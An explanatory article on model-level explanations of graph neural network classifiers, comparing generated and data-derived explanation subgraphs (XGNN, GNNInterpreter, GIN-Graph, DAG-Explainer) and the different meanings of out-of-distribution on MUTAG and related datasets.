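# Data-aware and out-of-distribution explanations of graph classifiers

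## Graph classifiers and the structures used to explain them

A graph classifier is a neural network that assigns a whole graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms and bonds, to a class. Researchers often explain such a network by showing a small structure that it associates with a class. Lv and Chen (2023), in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained classifiers to identify mutagenic molecules, which cause mutations in bacteria. They then ran XGNN, a program that builds structures a classifier scores highly. Every structure that XGNN built for the mutagenic class scored 1.0, the highest possible score, but no molecule in the data contains any of these structures.

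### From atoms and bonds to a class score

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Both can carry labels. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, a node label names the element, and an edge label can record the type of bond. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) represents a graph with n nodes as two matrices that a network can take as input. The feature matrix has one row for each node. An atom's row has a 1 in the column for its element and 0 everywhere else. The adjacency matrix has n rows and n columns, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the row's node to the column's node.

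Graph neural networks (GNNs) process these matrices by message passing. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) calls them the dominant deep learning model for graph data. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks one layer of message passing into three computations. First, the network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current vectors. Second, it aggregates the messages arriving at each node, for instance by adding or averaging them. Third, it combines the result with the node's own vector to produce a new one. After one layer an atom's vector depends on its direct neighbours, after two layers it also depends on atoms two bonds away, and so on.

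Suppose a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygens (O–N–O), and each atom's vector holds two numbers, one for nitrogen and one for oxygen. The nitrogen starts as (1, 0) and each oxygen as (0, 1). If the layer simply replaces each atom's vector with the average of its own and its neighbours' vectors, the nitrogen, which has two oxygen neighbours, becomes (1/3, 2/3). Each oxygen, which has one nitrogen neighbour, becomes (1/2, 1/2).

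The network now has three vectors and needs one for the whole graph. This step is pooling. Averaging the three vectors gives (4/9, 5/9).

Arranging the same atoms as a chain, O–O–N, changes the pooled vector. The end oxygen stays at (0, 1), the middle one becomes (1/3, 2/3), the nitrogen becomes (1/2, 1/2), and the pooled vector is (5/18, 13/18). Before message passing, both arrangements average to (1/3, 2/3) because they contain the same atoms, so the difference comes only from the message-passing step.

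The last layers of the network turn the pooled vector into one probability per class. The probability for a class is its class score, which many papers also call the model's confidence. With invented weights, the last layers in the example multiply the nitrogen number by 9, subtract 3, and convert the result x to a value between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^(−x)). O–N–O then scores 0.73 for the mutagenic class and O–O–N scores 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 puts them in different classes.

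Real networks do the same with more numbers and with weights that come from training. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, one layer computes

$$X_{i+1} = f(D^{-1/2}\hat{A}D^{-1/2}X_iW_i)$$

Here $X_i$ holds the current node vectors, and $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour. $D$ holds each node's number of neighbours, itself included, $W_i$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero. Instead of the plain average in the example, the two factors of $D$ give a message between nodes with $d_1$ and $d_2$ neighbours the weight $1/\sqrt{d_1 d_2}$. The GCN that Lv and Chen trained on molecules has three such layers with 128 numbers per atom, average pooling, and two further layers that produce the class scores.

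This arithmetic works the same way whether or not the graph could exist. If an oxygen atom has six bonds, the layer combines six messages just as it would combine two, and the classifier still outputs a score.

### Subgraphs and the two levels of explanation

A small graph is a subgraph of a larger one if its nodes can be matched to different nodes of the larger graph so that the labels agree and every edge in the small graph matches an edge in the larger one. Lv and Chen write this as s ⊑ g. For example, O–N–O is a subgraph of nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbons with an NO2 group attached, but O–O–N is not. The comparison could also include bond types, but Lv and Chen leave them out of their molecule experiments, as XGNN's creators did, so only elements and connections have to match. An explanation subgraph is a small graph offered as the structure that leads the classifier to predict a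 class.

An explanation can concern one prediction or the classifier's behaviour in general. Instance-level explanations concern one prediction, such as why a particular molecule was classified as mutagenic. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, produces this type of explanation by searching the input graph for a small subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction. This is the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the class when the network receives only that part of the graph. The number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph, so GNNExplainer cannot try them all. Instead, it gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and drops the edges whose final weights are low.

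A model-level explanation drops the single input and describes what leads the classifier to a class in general. (Lv and Chen use "local" and "global" for the two levels.) Yuan and colleagues define their target as

$$G^* = \operatorname{argmax}_G P(f(G) = c)$$

that is, the graph $G$ to which the classifier $f$ gives the highest probability for class $c$. Their case for working at this level is partly one of labour, since a person might have to look through explanations for a great many molecules before trusting the network. They concede that the general account is less precise about any one of those molecules. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, who built a later model-level explainer called GraphTrail, object to instance-level methods on a different ground: such methods do not recover how the network combines several structures to reach its predictions.

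The two definitions also differ in which graphs they search, and this causes much of the trouble with generated molecules. GNNExplainer selects parts of an actual input, so its explanation of a graph in the dataset always occurs in the data. The search for $G^*$ covers all graphs. Yuan and colleagues added a penalty for atoms with too many bonds but still warned that their generated graphs may not represent real compounds. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a survey with the same first author, says of model-level explanations in general that the patterns "may not even exist in the real-world". This risk comes from generating structures freely, not from seeking model-level explanations. Lv and Chen also seek model-level explanations, but they allow only subgraphs of the dataset as answers.

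### Three datasets

MUTAG holds 188 molecules. *Graph kernels based on tree patterns for molecules* reports that, when tested on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, 125 showed high mutagenic activity and 63 showed little or none. The standard procedure is the Ames test, which exposes the bacterium to a compound and records whether mutations follow (*Generating Graphs for a Reason*, 2026). The atoms in MUTAG are carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, iodine, chlorine and bromine.

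The name "MUTAG" is ambiguous, because several papers use it for a different set of 4,337 molecules. These include the paper by Ying and colleagues, *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual* (2022). *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) lists the larger set separately, as Mutagenicity. Citations don't distinguish the two sets, since Yuan and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Asim Kumar Debnath and others for their MUTAG, and Ying and colleagues cite the same paper for the 4,337 molecules. The sets can be distinguished by the average size of their molecules. Lv and Chen and the XGNN paper both report averages of 17.93 atoms and 19.79 bonds, which match the *GNNX-BENCH* totals for the 188 molecules (3,371 atoms and 3,721 bonds). Molecules in the larger set average about 30 atoms.

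The mix-up matters most for a carbon ring with an NO2 group, a structure that recurs throughout this literature. According to the 2022 paper on counterfactual and factual reasoning, a benzene ring with NO2 is the only motif that discriminates between the classes in the 4,337 molecules. It can hardly do so in the 188 molecules, which are all aromatic and hetero-aromatic nitro compounds, so a classifier for this set has to pick up finer differences. The chemistry also suggests that the motif alone does not determine mutagenicity. *Bacterial mutagenicity test data* treats nitro groups on aromatic rings as a typical warning sign, but nitrobenzene itself is not mutagenic, and neither were five of the nine nitrobenzenes in that collection.

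The second dataset, Is_Acyclic, is synthetic. Yuan and colleagues built it so that the right answer would be known in advance. Graphs that contain a cycle form one class, and the rest form the other. The cyclic graphs are grids, rings, wheels and circular ladders. The acyclic ones are stars, paths and two kinds of tree. Nodes have no labels, so the network takes as input each node's degree, the number of edges that meet there. The graphs average 28.46 nodes and 30.04 edges. Lv and Chen's table swaps these two figures, which cannot be right because every graph in these families is connected, and a connected graph has at most one more node than it has edges.

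In Is_Acyclic, a subgraph can explain the cyclic class but not the acyclic one. A ring appears in every cyclic graph and in no acyclic graph, so it separates the classes perfectly. A star or a path does not, because it can also appear in a cyclic graph; a wheel, for example, contains a star. A graph is acyclic because it has no ring, and a subgraph can't show that absence because it only shows what is present.

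Highschool, the third dataset, consists of networks of face-to-face contact between students, with a simulated epidemic on each. At each contact, an infected student passes on the disease with probability 0.2 in the ordinary epidemic and 0.8 in the high-risk one, and the classifier has to tell which epidemic occurred. Node labels mark who is infected. Each edge label counts the contacts two students had while only one of them was infected. Lv and Chen chose GINE because this type of GNN takes edge labels as input.

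The method matches one in *Temporal Graph Kernels for Classifying Dissemination Processes* (2019), which started from contacts recorded in twenty-second intervals over seven days and extracted 180 smaller networks. Each simulation began with one infected student and ran until half the network was infected or no further infection was possible, so the number of infected students does not reveal the class. The 2019 networks average 52.3 students and Lv and Chen's average 13.71, so the two versions are not interchangeable. In both, the simulation changes the labels but not the pattern of contacts, so an explanation that shows only who met whom, without the labels, cannot show what distinguishes the classes.

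Lv and Chen's classifiers reach accuracies between 0.963 and 0.999 on the training data of all three sets. Training accuracy is acceptable for a study of what a network has learned from its data, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform on new molecules. The evidence base is also small by current standards. The Ames benchmark in *Generating Graphs for a Reason* has 6,301 distinct compounds after cleaning, more than thirty times as many as MUTAG. Tortorella (2025) offers 15 datasets for testing explanations of molecule classifiers, and argues that results on explainers need a large collection of benchmarks to be significant. A ranking of methods on MUTAG, Is_Acyclic and Highschool is a weak guide to how they would perform on other datasets. A single clear failure on one of the three is more informative, because it shows that the failure can happen.

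### Three ways to fail

Lv and Chen distinguish three such failures and illustrate each on MUTAG. Two of the examples use instance-level methods, SubgraphX and GNNExplainer. This is somewhat unfair to those methods, because a structure that explains the prediction for one molecule is not guaranteed to apply to the rest of the class. The examples do show what goes wrong when someone treats such a structure as an explanation of the class.

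A structure can fail as an explanation in three ways. First, the classifier may not recognise it. SubgraphX found a ring of six carbons for the mutagenic class, but the ring's class score is only 0.0028. Second, the structure may not occur in the data. One of XGNN's structures has oxygen atoms with four and six bonds, where oxygen's valency allows two, and it occurs in no molecule of the set. Third, the structure may not separate the classes. Lv and Chen track this failure by counting the graphs for and against a structure (its support and denial). The carbon ring with NO2 that GNNExplainer found scores 0.99998 and occurs in 91.2% of the mutagenic molecules (114 of 125), but it also occurs in 84.1% of the others (53 of 63).

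## What it means for an explanation to lie outside the data

Lv and Chen mark the structures that XGNN built for mutagenic molecules as "OOD" (out-of-distribution) because no molecule in the dataset contains them. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same abbreviation for structures taken straight from the data, such as the NO2 group in MUTAG. The classifier learned from whole molecules, so its output may be unreliable for NO2 alone, which has only two bonds. Both uses are acceptable, but they refer to different tests, and researchers apply at least two more tests for much the same purpose. A structure can easily pass some of the four and fail the others.

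### Four tests

A structure s passes the occurrence test if s ⊑ g for at least one graph g, of any class, in a stated collection. Lv and Chen use "OOD" only to mean that a structure fails this test.

Under the rule test, a structure passes if it could be part of a graph the domain permits. For molecules the usual rule is valency, which limits how many bonds an atom of each element can form, with a double bond counting as two. An atom may have fewer bonds than the limit, since the others could connect it to hydrogen or the rest of the molecule. Lv and Chen have no bond types, so they can only count neighbours, but XGNN's oxygen atoms fail even this weaker check. The rule also has to suit the way chemists draw the molecules. Nitrogen usually forms three bonds, but in a nitro group it has one double and two single bonds, which count as four, so a strict limit of three would exclude every nitro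 compound in MUTAG.

Statistical closeness replaces the rule with a measurement. A structure passes if a chosen quantity falls within a range set from the data. The quantity might be the number of edges per node, the vector that the classifier computes for a graph, or a probability density estimated by another model. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) requires the number of edges per node to lie within three standard deviations of the class mean. For the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG, it gives a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.044, so the range runs from 0.988 to 1.252. A ring of six carbons has exactly one bond per atom and just passes. O–N–O has two bonds for three atoms, or 0.67, and fails, although it occurs throughout the data. A connected structure without a ring has one fewer bond than atoms, so it needs at least 84 atoms to pass. Yet Yue and colleagues give NO2 as an example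 of a good small explanation, so the range presumably has to change with the size of the structure.

The whole-graph test treats the structure as a complete input. Zheng and colleagues supply the pieces of an exact definition. Take a set of whole graphs, $\mathcal{G}$, that together have a probability above 1 − ε under the distribution that produced the training graphs, where ε is small. A structure passes if it belongs to this set as it stands, with nothing around it. If it does not, its distance from the set is

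$$d(\mathcal{G}, s) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} d(g, s)$$

where d(g, s) is the number of edges by which the two graphs differ. Nobody knows the true distribution of MUTAG-like molecules, so in practice researchers argue from visible differences. Zheng and colleagues point to size. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, point to connectedness, since deleting a single edge can split a graph in two and the classifier may have trained only on connected graphs. They therefore want explanations to use only graphs that fit the training distribution, a requirement they call Distribution Compliant Explanation.

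Statistical closeness and the whole-graph test would give the same result if the density estimate for whole graphs were perfect. The measures used in practice are much cruder, so a lone carbon ring can have an acceptable ratio of bonds to atoms and still look nothing like a MUTAG molecule.

### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to molecules, with Yue and colleagues' range of bonds per atom as the statistical measure.

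| Structure | Occurs in the data | Obeys valency | Statistically close | Resembles a whole training graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene ring cut from its molecule | Yes | Yes | Barely (1.00) | No: six atoms and no nitro group |
| O–N–O cut from a nitro group | Yes | Yes | No (0.67) | No: three atoms |
| Valid molecule that nobody included | Only if a larger molecule in the data contains it | Yes | Depends on the molecule | Yes, if it is a similar kind of compound |
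| Oxygen with six carbon neighbours, two pairs of which also share a bond | No, unless the data contain an error | No | Yes (1.14) | No |
| Fragment found in one molecule with the wrong class label | Yes | Yes, if the atoms and bonds are right | Depends on its shape | No, unless it is most of the molecule |

A valid molecule held back for testing may not occur among the training graphs, even though it is the kind of input the classifier is meant to handle. Absence from the training data therefore does not by itself make a structure strange.

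Lv and Chen sometimes write as if an explanation outside the data could not be valid. They mark most of the structures that XGNN built for the cyclic class of Is_Acyclic as absent from the data, and conclude that nobody can argue for their validity. That seems too strong for this dataset, where the true class depends only on whether a graph has a cycle. A graph of five nodes that all connect to one another contains cycles, so it belongs to the cyclic class, even though no grid, ring, wheel or circular ladder contains it. Similarly, for Highschool, Lv and Chen describe four infected students who all had risky contacts with one another, which looks like a typical high-risk epidemic, but reject this as an explanation because it occurs in no graph of the dataset.

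Averages can hide an impossible atom, as the oxygen in the table shows. Its structure has seven atoms and eight bonds, which is close to the class mean, so the ratio of bonds to atoms does not reveal the problem. A valency check detects it immediately.

A wrong class label doesn't affect whether a fragment occurs in the data, so a fragment that appears once, in a mislabelled molecule, passes an occurrence test as easily as one that appears a hundred times. A mistake in the atoms is worse. If someone had recorded an oxygen with three neighbours, the structure around it would occur in the data and still break the rules of chemistry. A minimum count gives some protection. Lv and Chen's own method, DAG-Explainer, considers only structures above a frequency threshold, which they set at 1% for MUTAG. This is 1.88 of the 188 molecules, so a structure must appear in at least two unless the program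 rounds down.

### How a program checks for occurrence

To test a structure against a dataset, a program has to solve the subgraph isomorphism problem once for each graph, or until it finds a match. McCreesh, Prosser and colleagues (2018), in *When Subgraph Isomorphism is Really Hard*, call the small graph the pattern P and the large one the target T. In symbols, a match is a function i from the nodes of P to different nodes of T such that

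$$v, w \text{ adjacent in } P \;\Rightarrow\; i(v), i(w) \text{ adjacent in } T, \qquad \ell(v) = \ell(i(v))$$

Here ℓ(v) is the label of node v. The simplest method is to try every such function. There are 18 × 17 × … × 12 = 160,392,960 ways to place a pattern of seven atoms on a molecule of 18 atoms, which is about the average size in MUTAG. Each additional atom in the pattern multiplies the count.

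No known algorithm avoids this explosion in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. A fast general method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is finding k people in a network who all know each other, which is subgraph isomorphism with a pattern of k fully connected nodes. But the problem is this hard only when the pattern can grow. A fixed pattern of k nodes has at most $n^k$ placements in a target of n nodes, which is polynomial in n and manageable when both k and n are small.

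Lv and Chen checked XGNN's structures with VF2, an algorithm that Cordella, Foggia and colleagues (2004), in *A (Sub)Graph Isomorphism Algorithm for Matching Large Graphs*, designed to save memory and time. VF2 builds a match one pair of nodes at a time and, for a connected pattern, extends it only to neighbours of nodes it has already placed. Take the search for O–N–O in nitrobenzene, starting from the nitrogen:

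1. The pattern's nitrogen can only go on the molecule's one nitrogen.
2. The first oxygen must go on a neighbour of that nitrogen. The neighbours are a carbon, which has the wrong label, and two oxygens. VF2 takes one of the oxygens.
3. The second oxygen must go on an unused neighbour of the nitrogen with the right label. The other oxygen fits, and the match is complete.

For O–O–N, the search again matches the nitrogen first and then the middle oxygen. The last oxygen must match an unused neighbour of the middle one, but the middle oxygen's only neighbour is the nitrogen, which is already matched. VF2 backtracks and tries the molecule's other oxygen in the middle position, which fails for the same reason. No options remain, so O–O–N does not occur in nitrobenzene. This result is exact because VF2 stops only when it has found a match or ruled out every possibility.

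Following neighbours greatly reduces the search. If no atom has more than four neighbours, at most 18 × 4⁶ = 73,728 placements of seven connected atoms remain, and the labels rule out most of those. In theory, the search can still be very slow. *Graph Isomorphism*, a documentation page for the Boost graph library, gives VF2's running time as proportional to V² at best and V! · V at worst, where V is the number of nodes.

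McCreesh and colleagues measured how much this matters for molecules. They searched 40,000 molecules, averaging 45 atoms each, for patterns of 8, 16 and 32 bonds. A simple constraint solver, which keeps a list of possible positions for every pattern node and backtracks when a list runs empty, took at most 12 milliseconds per pattern and molecule. Its hardest case took 287 recursive calls. VF2 keeps no such lists, so it does not rule out at the start, for example, fitting a pattern with two iodines into a molecule with one. Its hardest case took 168,569 calls. That would still take under three seconds at the roughly 70,000 calls a second VF2 made in their tests on small random graphs. McCreesh and colleagues had to generate special random graphs, with about 20 nodes in the pattern and 150 in the target, to get problems that were too hard for good solvers. Lv and Chen's candidates have between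 three and seven nodes, so the time needed for checking is not a serious obstacle for MUTAG.

### Choices that change the answer

The search is exact, but its result depends on what counts as a match, and labels are the easiest part to get wrong. According to *VF2 Algorithm*, a manual page for the Python graph library NetworkX, the search ignores labels unless the user adds a comparison. Without one, O–O–N matches any three atoms in a row, so it occurs in every MUTAG molecule. Stricter comparisons find fewer matches. The six-carbon rings of benzene and cyclohexane match if only the elements have to agree, but not if the bond types do too. In Highschool, where edge labels are counts, exact matching treats a pair of students with four risky contacts as different from a pair with five, so a structure could be counted as absent from the data only because of such a difference.

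The definition above is non-induced, meaning that the matched nodes of the target may have edges between them that the pattern lacks. In the induced version, nodes that are not adjacent in the pattern must not be adjacent in the target. A chain of six carbons occurs in a benzene ring under the non-induced definition but not under the induced one, because the ring has a bond between the two ends of the chain.

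The choice of matching also affects Is_Acyclic. A star with five arms occurs in a wheel with six rim nodes if extra edges are allowed, but not under induced matching, because any five of the six rim nodes include two that are adjacent. Under induced matching, a structure can therefore specify that certain edges are missing, though only among its own nodes.

Graph libraries differ on whether a subgraph match must be induced. In NetworkX, "subgraph" means an induced subgraph, and a separate function does the looser check. The VF2 function in igraph accepts non-induced matches. In the forum thread *Incorrect/Inconsistent subgraph identification when using get_subisomorphisms_vf2?*, a user took this for a bug after igraph found a square among four nodes that had an extra edge between them. Lv and Chen say they used VF2 but not which version of the problem they solved with it. Their conclusion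 about the oxygen with six bonds holds under either version, since both need an oxygen with at least six neighbours in the data. For a less extreme structure, the induced version could find no match where the non-induced version finds one, but never the reverse.

Larger structures are also less likely to occur in the data, because any match for a structure contains a match for each of its parts, so adding an atom can only lose matches. Glocal, an earlier method by Lv and Chen, explained the mutagenic class with a structure of three bonds that occurs in every MUTAG molecule, while a structure as large as a whole molecule will rarely occur anywhere else. The number of possible structures also grows quickly with size. The seven elements in MUTAG can form 196 chains of three atoms and 412,972 chains of seven, and 188 molecules can contain only a small fraction of the seven-atom chains. A comparison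 of how often two methods produce structures absent from the data should therefore hold size fixed. Lv and Chen did this on MUTAG by giving XGNN's explanations the same number of atoms as DAG-Explainer's, so size alone does not account for XGNN's failures there.

Finally, whether a structure lies outside the data depends on which graphs one searches. Lv and Chen search all graphs in the dataset, which are also the graphs they trained on. That is the right collection for checking whether the classifier could have learned a structure from examples. Searching held-out graphs instead tests whether the structure turns up in new data, and for rare structures the result is mostly luck. If 38 of the 188 molecules are held out at random, a structure that occurs in two of the 188 will be missing from the held-out set about 64% of the time, and one that occurs in ten will be missing about 10% of the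 time. A larger collection, such as the 4,337 molecules also called MUTAG, could contain structures that the 188 lack.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In Lv and Chen's tables, "OOD" means that the program found no match for a structure in any graph of the dataset. The valency violations in these structures are a separate problem, since a valid molecule that the dataset lacks would also count as OOD. Zheng and colleagues and Faber and colleagues use the term for inputs that differ from the whole graphs seen in training, even if those graphs contain them as parts. Yue and colleagues use statistical closeness and call the graphs they reject "invalid".

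Lv and Chen blur the distinction when they write that taking candidates from the dataset already makes them "compliant with the data distribution". Taking them from the dataset guarantees that they occur in the data, and that they obey valency if the data do, but not that they resemble whole molecules. DAG-Explainer's candidates for MUTAG have three to seven atoms, while the molecules average about 18, and Lv and Chen obtain each candidate's class score by feeding it to the classifier on its own. These explanations are out-of-distribution in Zheng and colleagues' sense, as XGNN's are. "Absent from the data" would be a clearer label for what the tables record.

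## Generating structures that the classifier scores highly

XGNN searches for the graph that gets the highest score for a class, whether or not anything like it occurs in the data. The idea comes from input optimisation, a technique for image classifiers in which a researcher keeps the trained network fixed, starts from a random image and gradually adjusts the pixels until the class's score is high.

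Yuan and colleagues could not do this directly with graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Half a bond would mean nothing to a chemist. Rules such as valency also give no gradient for the adjustments to follow. They therefore trained a second neural network, the generator, to build a graph one edge at a time. They used reinforcement learning, in which each new edge receives a numerical reward and training makes choices with high rewards more likely.

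### How XGNN builds a graph

The user picks the first atom, often a carbon, and sets a maximum number of atoms. XGNN then repeats these steps:

1. The generator chooses an atom in the current graph as the start of the new edge.
2. It chooses the end of the edge, which can be another atom in the graph or a new atom of any of the seven elements in MUTAG.
3. The program adds the edge, feeds the new graph to the classifier and computes the reward.
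4. It adjusts the generator's weights according to the reward.
5. If the reward is negative, it removes the edge again, which is the roll-back.

The reward at step t is

$$R_t = \Big[p(G_{t+1}) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big] + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[p(\text{Rollout}_j(G_{t+1})) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big] + \lambda_2 R_{t,r}$$

Here $G_{t+1}$ is the graph with the new edge, p is its score for the chosen class, and ℓ is the number of classes. In a rollout, the generator continues from $G_{t+1}$ until the graph is finished, and the classifier scores the result. XGNN does this m = 10 times per step. The last term, $R_{t,r}$, penalizes rule violations, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

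Suppose the target is the mutagenic class and the generator has just attached a nitrogen to a lone carbon. If C–N scores 0.3, the first term is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which counts against the edge. But if the ten completed graphs score 0.9 on average, the second term is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, since $\lambda_1$ is 1 on MUTAG. The total is 0.2, so the edge stays. The rollouts let the generator keep an edge that lowers the score now but could become part of something like a nitro group.

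The rules forbid a second edge between the same two nodes, a graph above the size limit and, on MUTAG, an atom with more neighbours than its valency allows. On MUTAG any violation sets the reward to −1, so the program should always remove the edge. On Is_Acyclic a violation subtracts 1 from the reward, and the other two terms add up to at most 1, so a forbidden edge cannot earn a positive reward.

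The formula for adjusting the weights seems to have an extra minus sign. The loss is $-R_t$ times the cross-entropy of the generator's two choices. Cross-entropy normally means minus the logarithm of a choice's probability, so minimising this loss would make rewarded choices less likely.

On Is_Acyclic, XGNN's graphs for the cyclic class always contained a cycle, and those for the acyclic class never did. With a limit of three nodes, XGNN produced a triangle for the cyclic class. It scored only 0.7544, but according to Yuan and colleagues no other three-node graph scores higher. On MUTAG, graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO2, while chlorine was common in those for the non-mutagenic class. But XGNN could also generate graphs with chlorine that scored highly as mutagenic. Whatever atom it started from, it reached a high mutagenic score with at most five atoms.

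The limit on neighbours was the only chemistry in the reward, which is why they warned that the graphs might not be real compounds.

### Perfect scores and impossible atoms

Lv and Chen tested XGNN on two MUTAG classifiers, a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. For each explanation their own method found, they ran XGNN once starting from each element in it. Their figure shows seventeen graphs, ten for the GCN and seven for the GIN. All of them score 1.0 and are absent from the data, so the result holds for both classifiers.

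The oxygen atoms with four and six bonds are harder to explain, because the published algorithm gives a third bond on an oxygen a reward of −1 and immediately removes it. The runs presumably used a looser limit than the paper's or did not apply one, so the impossible atoms are weak evidence against XGNN's design. The generated structures' absence from the data is stronger evidence, because no part of the algorithm checks for it.

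Other groups got lower scores from XGNN. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) reports running XGNN with its published MUTAG settings on a new classifier and generating 1,000 graphs per class. The average score was 0.986 for the mutagenic class and 0.991 for the non-mutagenic class. On Is_Acyclic, XGNN never produced a graph of more than two nodes, despite long tuning, and its graph for the cyclic class scored 0.076. *D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that XGNN's graphs averaged 0.523 with six atoms and 0.875 with eight on the paper's molecule classifier. Even when XGNN finds a high-scoring structure, the score is weak evidence that the structure is realistic.

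### Why a high score is cheap

To see why, suppose a simple classifier ignores bonds and computes the share of atoms that are nitrogen or oxygen. It multiplies this share by 4 to get the logit x, then converts x to a score with 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The classifier uses mean pooling, because the share is an average over atoms.

Nitroanthracene has three fused carbon rings and one nitro group, which makes 17 atoms without the hydrogens. Three of them are nitrogen or oxygen, so the logit is 4 × 3/17 = 0.71 and the score is 0.67. If five nitrogen and oxygen atoms are joined in any way, the share of nitrogen and oxygen is 1, so the logit is 4 and the score is 0.98.

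Real molecules can hardly score as high as the generated structures. Nitrobenzene scores 0.79, and a benzene ring with three nitro groups scores 0.92. The carbons in the ring lower the average, so the quickest way to raise the score is to leave them out. The training data may not include any graphs without carbons, but the classifier still scores such graphs with the same arithmetic.

Many structures also share the highest score. Every graph made only of nitrogen and oxygen gets 0.98, including one in which an oxygen has six neighbours. Few of these graphs occur in molecules, so a generator rewarded only for the score will usually produce one that doesn't.

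Adding the atoms' vectors instead of averaging them replaces one loophole with another. Repeating a favourable part can now raise a structure's score, so a generator tends to produce large graphs full of copies of that part. Wang and Shen penalize the number of edges partly for this reason.

Real classifiers respond to bonds as well as atoms, so not every odd graph scores highly. Wang and Shen gave their classifier 1,000 random graphs of about the size of a MUTAG molecule. The average mutagenic score was 0.068, so XGNN's 0.986 for that class reflects a successful search. XGNN's 0.991 for the non-mutagenic class is only a small improvement over the random graphs, which averaged 0.932.

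### Staying close to the class average

Wang and Shen saw the problem as one of unrestricted search: the best score may lie far outside the training distribution. They also disliked XGNN's remedy of hand-written rules, which take expertise and which some fields cannot state exactly. Their method, GNNInterpreter, measures closeness with the classifier's own pooled vectors:

$$\max_G \; \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\big)$$

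The first term, $\phi_c(G)$, is the logit for class c. ψ(G) is the pooled vector of the generated graph, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average pooled vector of the training graphs in that class. Their cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight μ sets how much this similarity counts.

GNNInterpreter gets around the all-or-nothing edges by adjusting probabilities. Each pair of nodes has a number $\omega_{ij}$, which determines the probability of an edge between them. During the search the program draws a value between 0 and 1 for each pair,

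$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right)$$

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. When τ is small, most of these values are close to 0 or 1, so they behave almost like real edges. But they still change smoothly with $\omega_{ij}$, and the program can follow the gradient. Atom types work in a similar way. At the end, the program draws a definite graph from the probabilities.

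On MUTAG, 1,000 GNNInterpreter graphs for each class all scored 1.000. Training took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 seconds for XGNN. The example graph for the mutagenic class contained five NO2 groups, and the one for the non-mutagenic class contained no oxygen.

When Wang and Shen then removed the similarity term, the logit for the mutagenic class rose considerably, but NO2 disappeared from the graphs. This supports the idea that score and realism conflict, although Wang and Shen show only two graphs for each version. NO2 is also a doubtful measure, since it hardly separates the classes of MUTAG.

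With the simple classifier, whether such a term helps depends on its weight μ. Suppose the classifier's pooled vector holds two numbers, the share of nitrogen and oxygen atoms and the share of all other atoms, and nitroanthracene is typical of the class. The class average is then (3/17, 14/17). The cluster of five nitrogen and oxygen atoms has the vector (1, 0), and its cosine similarity to the average is only 0.21. The cluster's total is 4 + 0.21μ and nitroanthracene's is 0.71 + μ, so nitroanthracene scores higher only if μ is above about 4.2.

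Even a very large μ would not make the structure realistic, because the term can only penalize differences that appear in the pooled vector. Any graph with 3 nitrogen or oxygen atoms and 14 carbons has a cosine similarity of exactly 1, regardless of how its atoms are bonded. A real classifier's vector has more than two numbers, but it still only summarizes the graph, so very different graphs can have similar vectors.

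This also happens with trained networks. Yue and colleagues show two graphs for the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG that have a class score of nearly 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9. Neither graph is useful for understanding molecules, since in one almost every atom is joined to every other, and the other is little more than a chain.

Their filter on edges per node, with its limit of three standard deviations from the class mean, is meant to catch such cases. They also combine three measures into a validation score,

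$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}, \qquad d = e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where s is the cosine similarity, p is the class score and x is the number of edges per node. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x in the class, not the weight in GNNInterpreter's formula. Because the three measures multiply, one very low value is enough to bring the result close to zero. A chain of 17 atoms has 16/17 = 0.94 edges per node, about four standard deviations below the mean of 1.12. With a class score of 1 and a similarity of 0.95, its validation score would be only 0.06. The two bad graphs score close to 0, and the example that Yue and colleagues consider valid scores 0.63.

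### Learning what whole graphs look like

The filter can reject a graph but gives no guidance on how to build a better one. For that, Yue and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing networks. One turns random numbers into graphs. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell these graphs from real ones. The generator improves by making graphs that the discriminator rates as real, and in their method, GIN-Graph, also by making graphs that the classifier assigns to the chosen class:

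$$\min_{\theta_G} \; L_G + \lambda L_c(f(\hat{g}), c)$$

$L_G$ is small when the discriminator takes the generated graph $\hat{g}$ for a real one, and $L_c$ is small when the classifier f gives it a high score for class c. (The "GIN" in the name stands for "generative interpretation network" and has nothing to do with the type of classifier.)

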